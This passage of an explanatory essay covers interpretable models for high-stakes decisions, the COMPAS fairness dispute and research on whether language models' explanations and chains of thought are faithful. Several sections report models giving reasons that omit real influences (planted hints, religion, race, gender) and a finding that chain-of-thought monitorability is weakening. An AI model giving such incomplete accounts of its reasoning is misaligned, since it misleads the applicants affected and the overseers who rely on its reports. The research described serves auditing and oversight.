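Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending, which scores each defendant from 1 to 10. Its vendor, Northpointe (now equivant), collects answers to 137 questions. Rudin describes the model as using more than 130 factors, but equivant states in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the questions concern defendants' needs and are not used to calculate the risk score.

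The company has published the general form of the score for violent crime:

violent risk = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The last three inputs are subscales, each built from several answers. The company doesn't disclose the weights or how it combines answers into subscales. A person could follow a formula like this, so COMPAS is a black box because of secrecy rather than complexity.

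Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS formula from public records. They looked at the lowest score at each age. The people with these scores mostly had no criminal history, so age should account for nearly all of their score. According to the documentation, the lowest scores should lie on a straight line when plotted against age. But for general reoffending, they fell by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 up to 50 and by 0.021 after that. Either the documentation is misleading or one of the researchers' assumptions is wrong, and only the company that makes COMPAS can check.

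Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to correct. A parole board denied Glenn Rodríguez release because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He later found the error on his form but could not show that it had affected the score.

Longer forms contain more such errors. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 137 items has at least one error about 75% of the time (1 − 0.99¹³⁷). According to Rudin and colleagues' list of subscales, each risk score uses about 28 of the items, so the chance that a score uses at least one wrong entry is about 25%. For a model with three inputs, it would be about 3%.

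### The dispute about fairness

The public argument over COMPAS began in 2016 with *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the US news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
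|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| People with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a higher score. Northpointe rejected the charge of bias and relied on the kind of comparison in the last row, where a higher score means much the same for both groups.

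Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right about the numbers. For any yes-or-no prediction,

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the model flags, FNR is the share of reoffenders it misses, and PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% in both groups. The formula then gives an FPR of 45% for a group with a base rate of 51%, and 28% for a group with a base rate of 39%. Equalising the FPR would make the PPV or the FNR differ between the groups.

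The same conflict affects every imperfect model when base rates differ. Chouldechova notes that Jon Kleinberg and others proved a closely related result for calibration within each group. A court therefore has to decide which inequality matters more. If a high score leads to jail, there is a strong case for focusing on the false positive rate, because it measures how often people who would not have reoffended face that penalty.

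The base rates are also questionable. ProPublica counted new arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a data-processing mistake had left too many reoffenders in the two-year dataset. This inflated the reoffending rates but did not affect the false positive and false negative rates, which the story is best known for.

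### Inferring the use of race from an approximation

Rudin attacks ProPublica's second claim more directly. ProPublica fitted a regression that used race, age, sex, criminal history and later offending to predict whether a defendant would get a medium or high score. With the other factors held constant, Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score.

The regression approximates COMPAS, and an approximation can match a model's outputs while using different inputs. In Broward County, the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If the regression misdescribes how the score falls with age, it can attribute some of the effect of age to race. ProPublica's published regression used three age bands, not the straight-line effect of age that Rudin and colleagues say it assumed, but their objection still applies because the middle band groups people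 aged 26 and 44 together.

Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect from the COMPAS general score and tried to predict the remainder with and without race. The most accurate method had a typical error of 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. They concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history.

This undermines ProPublica's inference, but it does not show that COMPAS is fair. The researchers had none of the answers about work, education or drug use, and some of those questions could be proxies for race or poverty. Their reconstruction is an approximation that they cannot verify. ProPublica's finding about false positives comes from comparing scores with outcomes, so it does not rely on the regression.

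### Three rules with the same accuracy

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, trained an interpretable model on the Broward County data. It predicts whether police will arrest a defendant again within two years:

- If the defendant is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
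- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data held back from training, rule lists built this way were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. Both figures are modest, since predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right about 55% of the time, the share of defendants in ProPublica's two-year data who did not reoffend.

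The rule list also had an advantage because the researchers trained it on data from the county where they tested it. When a different study compared COMPAS with simple predictions, equivant complained that the researchers had no independent validation sample. But Angelino and colleagues found that their rule lists matched random forests, a black-box method that combines many decision trees, and that result is harder to attribute to a local advantage.

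Their program, CORELS, looks for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS builds them rule by rule and abandons a partial list as soon as it can prove that no completed version would beat the best list found so far. When it stops, it has proved that no other list made from the available conditions scores better on the training data. Older methods choose one rule at a time and offer no such proof, so when they produce a poor model, nobody knows whether a good simple one exists.

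### Why a simple model often exists

Rudin expects such results elsewhere because of the Rashomon effect. If a large and varied set of models fits a dataset almost equally well, a simple function can probably approximate some of them closely. The rival loan formula, for example, is as accurate as the original but has two terms instead of three.

One sign of a large set of accurate models is that quite different algorithms reach similar accuracy. This is common when the outcome, such as rearrest, depends heavily on things nobody recorded. The argument is weaker where data are plentiful and the outcome follows a complicated pattern, because then few models do well and all of them may be complex. Rudin presents the argument as a theory about what is likely, so it still has to be tested in each case.

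### The accuracy cost on tables

The newest large comparison has more mixed results than Rudin's examples. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, tested models on four collections of classification datasets. The table gives the average accuracy of five of these models.

| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
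|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (interpretable) | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |
| EBM (interpretable) | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| CatBoost (black box) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| TabICLv2 (black box) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| TICL³ (partly interpretable) | 85.6% | 87.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% |

An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, adds up a separate curve for each input, much like the model that Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia. CatBoost combines many decision trees. The EBM came within two percentage points of CatBoost on every collection and was slightly ahead on one, which fits Rudin's claim. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes an earlier comparison of additive models as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

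But black boxes have improved. TabICLv2 is a tabular foundation model, a pretrained network that uses a new dataset's labelled examples when it makes a prediction. It beat the EBM by 1.4 to 5.1 points. For a lender with 10,000 applicants, a gap of five points would mean 500 more wrong predictions with the EBM.

Logistic regression, one of the simple methods Rudin names, was four to nine points behind CatBoost. Its results also vary greatly between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. Logistic regression scored 0.701 on one dataset where the best black box scored 0.716, but 0.358 on another where the best black box scored 0.974. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models have a similar weakness when an outcome depends on several inputs jointly.

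These benchmarks do not test Rudin's claim exactly. She expects analysts to study an interpretable model's results, fix the data and try again, while the models in a benchmark are all trained on the same fixed table. Eisenberg and colleagues also limited the training data to 1,600 rows, far fewer than a large lender has. A lender can find out how much accuracy, if any, it would lose with an interpretable model only by training both kinds of model on its own records.

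### Images and text

Individual pixels, unlike the columns of a table, have little meaning, so a short rule list about them would be useless. Rudin's group instead built networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a clay-colored sparrow, for example, the network measures how closely the bird's head and throat resemble stored examples and adds up the weighted similarities. Rudin reported that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from. The comparison is part of the model's own calculation, but a neural network still computes the similarity, and a viewer can't see why two heads were rated as similar.

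Another approach, the concept bottleneck, makes a model first identify concepts that people can name and then base its answer only on those. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this often reduces accuracy because the list of concepts may omit something the task needs. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) avoids a fixed list by having a large multimodal model describe each picture in words, which a second program then classifies. People can read the description, but they can't follow how the first model produced it.

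The most ambitious attempt so far to build an interpretable large language model is Steerling, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). It uses more than 100,000 concepts, and its developers hope to reach millions. A user might be able to inspect the concepts behind one answer, but nobody could read the whole model the way a judge can read three rules.

No interpretable model can yet replace a general-purpose language model, but a lender could limit what it uses a language model for. The language model could extract an applicant's debt and job history from documents, and a short formula could make the decision. Staff could then check the two extracted numbers against the documents.

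### Testing the claim that a model is interpretable

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it, and they want such models to face the same tests as post-hoc explanations. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that gives each word a weight. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.

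TICL³, the new method in the table above, shows why the warning still matters. For each case, a tabular foundation model picks out similar past cases, and the method uses them to fit a linear formula that makes the prediction. Anyone can read the formula's coefficients, but Eisenberg and colleagues state that these do not show how an input affected the choice of past cases or the fitting. If a lender used TICL³, postcode could have a coefficient of zero and still determine which earlier borrowers the method compared with the applicant. A rule list has no hidden stage where an input could have this kind of effect.

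Even a fully readable model can be unjust. The Broward County rules predict arrest for a 19-year-old man with no criminal record but not for a woman of the same age and record. Angelino and colleagues found that their rule lists, like COMPAS, had much higher false positive rates for Black defendants. Rudin and colleagues found a similar disparity of about ten percentage points with a single rule that predicts arrest for everyone aged 24 or under.

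They conclude that transparency makes fairness easier to debate. With the rule list, a court can see that it would be counting youth and sex against people, and it can remove the first rule and measure the loss in accuracy. The court still has to compare error rates between groups, because the wording of the rules does not reveal the disparity.

### Why vendors sell black boxes

Rudin concedes that companies have little reason to follow her advice. A vendor can charge for each use of a secret score, but not for three rules that a judge could memorise. An error that keeps someone in prison harms the prisoner, not the vendor. Interpretable models can also be harder to build because they need expert knowledge and difficult optimisation. Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to keep models small took much longer to train.

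Vendors also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin replies that a good score should reward real improvement, so that raising it means becoming a better credit risk. Her reply holds for factors such as paying off debts, but less well for proxies such as postcode, which an applicant can change without becoming any more likely to repay.

Rudin proposes that governments forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule would be easier to adopt, but a vendor could satisfy it by testing one poor alternative. On the CC-18 datasets, a vendor of TabICLv2 could report a gap of 10.8 points by choosing logistic regression, or 3.2 by choosing an EBM. Billa and colleagues tested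 seven interpretable classification methods on 79 datasets and found no stable ranking, so a regulator couldn't prevent vendors from choosing a weak comparison by naming a single method. The regulator would need to require several methods or let outsiders enter their own models.

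## Language models that explain their own decisions

A language model can write reasons for its own decisions. An employer that screens résumés with one can ask why it rejected a candidate and get a few clear sentences about missing skills. Some models write their reasons after the answer, while others write a chain of thought first. A chain of thought can affect the answer because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next.

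Neither kind of text records the computation. A language model calculates each word using many parts of a large network at once, while an explanation is a single sequence of steps. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that such a sequence can describe at most one of the many routes that led to the answer.

Researchers traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined ordinary calculation with a kind of lookup table. The table had an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. People usually explain addition this way, and the model learned to write from text that people wrote.

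Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Suppose a lender's language model writes that an applicant has high debt, that people with high debt often default, and that it therefore refuses the loan.

- Each step must matter. If someone changes "high debt" to "low debt" in the text and the model still refuses, that step had no effect.
- The answer must depend on the reasoning. It does not if the postcode had already determined the refusal and the steps merely justify it.
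- The reasoning must include every important cause.
- The steps must be sound. Barez and colleagues apply this condition loosely, since a model can reason badly and describe its reasoning accurately.

Tests of the first condition can be hard to interpret. In one case, a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the line "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning. The model may never have used that line, or it may have had another way to reach the answer. Editing the reasoning can also produce text so unlike the model's own that the model's behaviour becomes unpredictable.

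Many researchers nevertheless treat a model's chain of thought as an account of its computation. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and 217 of them based a method or a safety argument on this assumption. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues the foundational demonstration that modern language models can leave a real influence on their answers out of the reasons they give. In one test, described by Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for a new question even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed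 arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

Later researchers put a suggested answer into the question. When this hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, whose rates of acknowledging influential hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

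These rates depend partly on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates also depend on which text researchers check. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Keyword searches are crude, but the gap is large. A loan officer who saw only the final answers would miss most of the acknowledgements.

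Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, because it may still correctly describe other causes of the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. In a loan decision, for example, the reasoning could omit the cause that makes the refusal unlawful.

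*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of frontier models. People can catch an AI system's misbehaviour by reviewing its actions or its chain of thought, but according to these tests, many of the properties that help them do so are weakening.

### Finding unstated factors with paired applications

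An employer is less interested in planted hints than in which facts in an ordinary résumé affect decisions without appearing in the reasons. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for such facts. It needs only the ability to submit applications and read the responses, and it works as follows:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes attributes that might affect the decision, such as gender or a formal writing style. It does not see the tested model's responses.
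2. For each attribute, the program produces two versions of an application that should differ in nothing else. A second check discards attributes whose edits change other things too, which removed 42% of the candidates.
3. The tested model decides on both versions and gives its reasons.
4. A statistical test determines whether the attribute shifts decisions in one direction.
5. Another language model reads the reasons in the pairs where the decision flipped. The attribute counts as unstated if the tested model cited it in at most 30% of them.

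The fourth step uses McNemar's test, which ignores every pair that received the same decision twice. If the attribute has no effect, the remaining flips should go either way about equally often. In its usual form the test calculates

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

where b is the number of pairs in which the model accepted only the first version and c the number in which it accepted only the second. Suppose 2,500 pairs of loan applications differ only in the applicant's gender. The model approves only the woman in 80 pairs and only the man in 40. Then χ² is 40² / 120, or 13.3, and chance alone would produce a value that high about 3 times in 10,000. The size of the effect is (80 − 40) / 2,500, or 1.6 percentage points.

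A search that tests many attributes will find some false effects by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divided the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of attributes they tested. With 50 attributes, the threshold would be 0.1%, and the invented result would still meet it.

The study tested seven models from 2025: two sizes of Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The models decided whether to interview job candidates (1,336 résumés), approve loans (2,500 invented applications) and admit students (1,500 invented applications). The table shows by how many percentage points each unstated factor shifted acceptance rates.

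| Task | In favour of women | In favour of racial or ethnic minorities | Other unstated factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 models, 2.8 to 5.1 | 5 models, 2.7 to 5.1 | Speaking Spanish (1 model, 4.0) |
| Loans | 5 models, 1.5 to 2.8 | 2 models, 2.0 to 6.0 | Good English (3 models, 2.1 to 4.8); formal tone (2 models, 3.3 to 4.4); minority religion (1 model, 3.7) |
| Admissions | 3 models, 2.6 to 6.0 | 4 models, 2.6 to 5.8 | None |

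Every gender effect favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured the minority group. The hiring result for Spanish came from QwQ-32B, although the job description did not mention languages.

Claude Sonnet 4 was given two loan applications with identical finances that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. It rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, explaining that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion. Across 2,500 pairs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

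The influence of religion was visible only in a comparison of the two responses. A loan officer who read either one alone would have found nothing wrong, because the debt ratio was real and a reasonable lender could have weighed it either way.

### What the paired test can and cannot establish

To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model 40 known biases that it did not state and 40 that it did. The method found 34 of the unstated biases, got the direction right each time, and correctly set aside all 40 stated ones. Its results were also fairly consistent. In five runs of the loan task on the smaller Gemma model, it found a gender effect every time and an effect of good English four times.

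Individual results are less certain than the overall pattern. The 95% confidence interval includes zero for about a third of the reported effects. The edits can also change more than they should. In the religion pair, for example, the program gave a Hindu affiliation to an applicant called Miguel Garcia, an unlikely combination that might itself have affected the decision. But unintended changes like this are unlikely to explain gender effects in the same direction across three tasks and several companies' models.

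The search can also miss biases, because it tests only attributes that a language model proposes and excludes factors that the model being tested often cites, even if they affect decisions. Grok 4.1 Fast cited one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 cited it in 6%. Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to the loan, which usually counted as citing it. A model that often mentions race can therefore be missing from the table, whether or not it treats applicants equally.

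A factor that a model leaves out of its explanation is not necessarily unfair. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean only that an attribute systematically shifts decisions, and they leave it to the user to judge whether it should. A university that teaches in English has good reason to prefer applicants with good English, even if a model doesn't mention that preference. A lender would find the same preference harder to defend, because repaying a loan doesn't require fluent English and fluency may be a proxy for ethnicity. The test gives an auditor a list of factors, but the auditor must still judge whether each one is relevant to the decision.

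### Explanations that help predict the model

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion by asking instead whether a model's explanations help an observer predict what it will do in similar cases. They reasoned that faithful explanations should. For example, if a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of a patient's age, an observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient.

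They took records from seven datasets, covering subjects such as diabetes, breast cancer, income and moral dilemmas. A model answered a yes-or-no question about one record and explained its answer. The researchers then picked a similar record that differed in one or two features. Five other language models predicted how the first would answer the new question, once without its explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

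gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observers' accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, their error rate falls from 0.30 to 0.21. The gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 0.30, which means the explanations removed 30% of the observers' errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made prediction worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 altered cases. Every model's explanations helped observers, with gains of 11% to 37%, corresponding to accuracy increases of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models. The conclusion was the same when observers read chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

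Any sensible explanation might help an observer, even if it came from a different model. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
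| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

In every family, a model's own explanations were better than an outside model's. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models know something about themselves that an outsider doesn't. The differences are statistically clear but small, and an outside model given only the question and answer could supply about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from general knowledge of what a sensible model would consider, as it did when a language model explained a model for predicting reoffending that it had never queried.

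Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 6% of cases for the best model and 15% for the smallest. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Moral dilemmas had the lowest average gain of any dataset, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes.

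Part of the remaining error comes from inconsistency, since nobody can fully predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8%, while the explanations achieved 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

### How both results can hold

A model's explanations can make its decisions predictable and still omit a discriminatory factor. Suppose a lender's language model refuses loans mainly because of high debt, but adding a sentence about a minority religion to the application turns 4 in every 100 refusals into approvals. Its explanations mention only debt. An observer who believes them will correctly predict that many refused applicants would get the loan if they had less debt. The observer will also predict that mentioning the religion would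 never change a refusal, which is right for 96 of every 100 refused applicants.

These explanations would score well on the measure used by Mayne and colleagues. Arcuschin and colleagues would report religion as an unstated factor, because the changed decisions all go in the same direction and religion never appears in the stated reasons. If the lender refused 100,000 applicants a year, the sentence would change the outcome for 4,000 of them.

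Another difference between the two experiments is that Arcuschin and colleagues changed one attribute and looked for a consistent shift, however small, while Mayne and colleagues used natural differences between records, most of which concern ordinary features such as blood pressure or occupation. Mayne and colleagues also checked whether explanations were more often misleading when a protected trait changed. On the income task, changes in sex, race or age did not raise the rate, but changes in education did. This suggests that the models mostly struggled to describe how they used the relevant facts. However, a shift of three or four points in approvals would hardly affect the rate of misleading explanations, so the check cannot rule out the effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found.

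A model's explanations can therefore help someone form a rough idea of how it behaves, but an auditor cannot rely on them to rule out discrimination. The average gain includes many easy predictions, while the auditor is looking for a small number of consistent exceptions.

### Editing what the model represents

Paired applications show that an attribute changes decisions, but not how. Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for the responsible part of the computation and alter it. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this for hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*.

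Karvonen and Marks began by showing that a common precaution, instructing a model not to discriminate, fails under more realistic conditions. Earlier studies had found that such instructions almost eliminated bias in simple tests. When Karvonen and Marks kept the instructions but added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared in favour of Black and female candidates. The gaps remained when they removed the phrases about diversity from one company's description.

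Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written justifications for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They looked especially closely at Claude Sonnet 4, which writes a longer chain of thought. Its decision flipped for 63 résumés when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never acknowledged either.

To correct the bias, they used the fact that a language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the network passes to the next. Concepts often correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. The researchers ran the model on invented scenarios about Black and white people and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gave a direction u that tracks race. While the model read a résumé, they changed each activation v to

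v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v · u measures how far the activation lies along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If one group's activations average 3 along this direction and the other's average 1, b is 2. Résumés at 2.8 and 1.1 would both move to 2, while the part of each activation perpendicular to that direction stays the same. The researchers did this at every layer for both race and gender.

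Editing the four open-weight models reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually below 1. The edit reduced scores on a broad test of knowledge by 0.1 points for one model and 3.7 for another. In settings where the models had been unbiased, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

One experiment suggests that the edit acted on the cause of the bias. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. A college can also indicate prestige or region, so this result alone did not show that race was responsible. But neutralising the race direction, which came from scenarios unrelated to these colleges, greatly reduced the gap.

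Editing the model therefore provides evidence unavailable from its written reasons or its decisions. The model did not mention race in its reasons, and its decisions showed only that the college mattered. When the researchers changed an internal quantity, the gap shrank, which linked the effect to something in the model that tracks race. The edit also gave them a way to reduce the bias without anticipating every combination of company, job and instruction.

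The method requires editing a model's activations, which a lender that rents the model over the internet usually cannot see or change. This is why Karvonen and Marks could not apply their correction to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. Researchers also have to know which trait to look for. The race direction may carry information about other things that differ between the groups. The study covered only Black and white candidates and only men and women. The edit also does not produce an explanation that a rejected candidate could use.

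A more ambitious approach, proposed by Barez and colleagues, is to find the internal activity that corresponds to each written step in a chain of thought and disrupt it to see whether the answer changes. Reasoning that passed this test might still omit something, but the steps it included would have contributed to the answer. Barez and colleagues say the detailed methods for doing this scale poorly, while less demanding ones mostly detect correlations.

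### Whether reasoning reduces bias

If a chain of thought affects the answer, asking a model to reason first might make its decisions fairer, even if the reasoning is incomplete. The evidence is mixed. In one of Karvonen and Marks's tests, three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, but no measurable gap when they reasoned first. The gap returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10%.

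*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) compared three open-weight models with their reasoning switched on and off. The models predicted income, reoffending and credit-card default from short profiles of people. Each profile had a twin that differed only in sex or, for reoffending, in race. Excluding unclear answers left 41,404 pairs.

| | Same answer for both twins with reasoning | Different answers with reasoning |
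|---|---|---|
| Same answer for both twins without reasoning | 37,208 | 3,508 |
| Different answers without reasoning | 620 | 68 |

Reasoning removed 620 differences between twins' answers and created 3,508, raising the share of pairs with different answers from 1.7% to 8.6%. The models were also confident in the new differences. In those pairs, the average gap between the probabilities they gave the twins rose from 0.02 to 0.84.

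The table also shows that reasoning resolved 90% of the existing differences and split only 9% of the pairs that had agreed. It created more differences than it removed because nearly all pairs agreed to begin with. Pan and colleagues make a similar point. Reasoning could therefore remove more differences than it creates in a model that starts out treating many twins differently.

These flips may not all be signs of prejudice. Among the new differences on the income task, the models predicted a high income only for the man in 754 pairs and only for the woman in 697, and the split was close in all three models. A small change of wording might alter a long chain of reasoning regardless of what the word means, and a nearly even split fits that explanation. That would still be a fault, but a different one from a consistent preference. The other tasks were less even. On credit-card default, the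 direction varied between models. On reoffending, the models predicted a new crime only for the non-white twin in 559 pairs and only for the white twin in 315, which looks more like a consistent preference.

Flips in opposite directions can cancel out and barely change the difference between groups, which also helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed. In the nine combinations of model and task, reasoning increased that difference in four, reduced it in four and left it about the same in one.

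Pan and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Apsel and Jones, which found that reasoning reduced implicit bias, as measured by tests modelled on psychological measures of unconscious associations. A model might do better on such a test and still make different decisions about two otherwise identical loan applicants.

Employers often ask models for a short rationale rather than a full chain of thought. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested whether writing two or three sentences of rationale before the decision makes hiring fairer. Tan, Khoo and colleagues wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and produced 4,000 variants without names, in which languages, hobbies and volunteering hinted at ethnicity and gender. Eighteen models either compared each variant with the plain résumé or scored every version.

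| Gap between the best- and worst-treated groups (0 to 1) | No rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two résumés | 0.065 | 0.072 |
| Scoring résumés separately | 0.063 | 0.072 |

The average gap widened slightly, but some models improved and others got worse, and no test for a consistent direction was significant. The experiment therefore shows that employers cannot count on asking for a rationale to make hiring fairer, but it does not show that asking for one makes hiring less fair.

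The models in the Singapore study generally favoured résumés that suggested a Chinese or white man and ranked those suggesting Malay or Indian women lowest, whereas Arcuschin et al. and Karvonen and Marks had found preferences for women and minorities. The studies differ in country, the clues they used and how the models made their decisions, so an employer cannot tell from any of them which applicants its own system will favour.

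## Explanations for the person who is refused

A company can audit its own model, but a rejected applicant usually has only the reasons given in the refusal. Laws in the European Union and the United States give many of these applicants a right to reasons, and some rules require the reasons to be faithful. Even a faithful explanation seldom provides enough evidence to get a refusal reversed.

### Why organisations might owe people reasons

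Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs through a hiring algorithm that used personality tests. A discrimination lawsuit alleged that the tests were irrelevant to the work and screened out people with certain mental health conditions. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh discusses his case in a 2022 article defending a right to explanation. According to Huang and Grote's *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), she bases the right on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy". People need to understand how organisations make decisions about them so that they can plan around the rules and challenge mistakes. Someone in Behm's position can do neither unless he knows that the personality test counted against him.

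Brand and Nannini's argument about the bank employee concerns what the employee owes, so it holds even if the applicant never reads the explanation. Vredenburgh's argument depends on whether applicants can use the explanations they receive, and several critics doubt that they can. Grote and Paulo (2025) argue that laypeople would need statistical training and knowledge of the subject to interpret explanations correctly. They would rather have independent institutions establish that models are safe. Taylor (2024) objects that explanations can miss the facts that made the difference in a case. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject the right to an explanation altogether, arguing that it would require more transparency than people expect of service companies, public policy or even good science.

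The doubt about whether applicants can understand explanations is justified for some explanations but not others. Few applicants could interpret a Shapley value of 0.175, but most could check whether the lender had recorded their debt correctly. Huang and Grote add that the critics' alternatives remove the individual's agency.

### Contesting a decision and changing one's circumstances

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking recourse. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts the refusal and asks what to change before applying again, while one who contests it believes the lender was wrong and asks for evidence to get the decision reversed.

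In the loan example, the lender could give the refused applicant in P with a long-held job either of two true statements:

- With low debt, you would have got the loan.
- At an address outside P, you would have got the loan.

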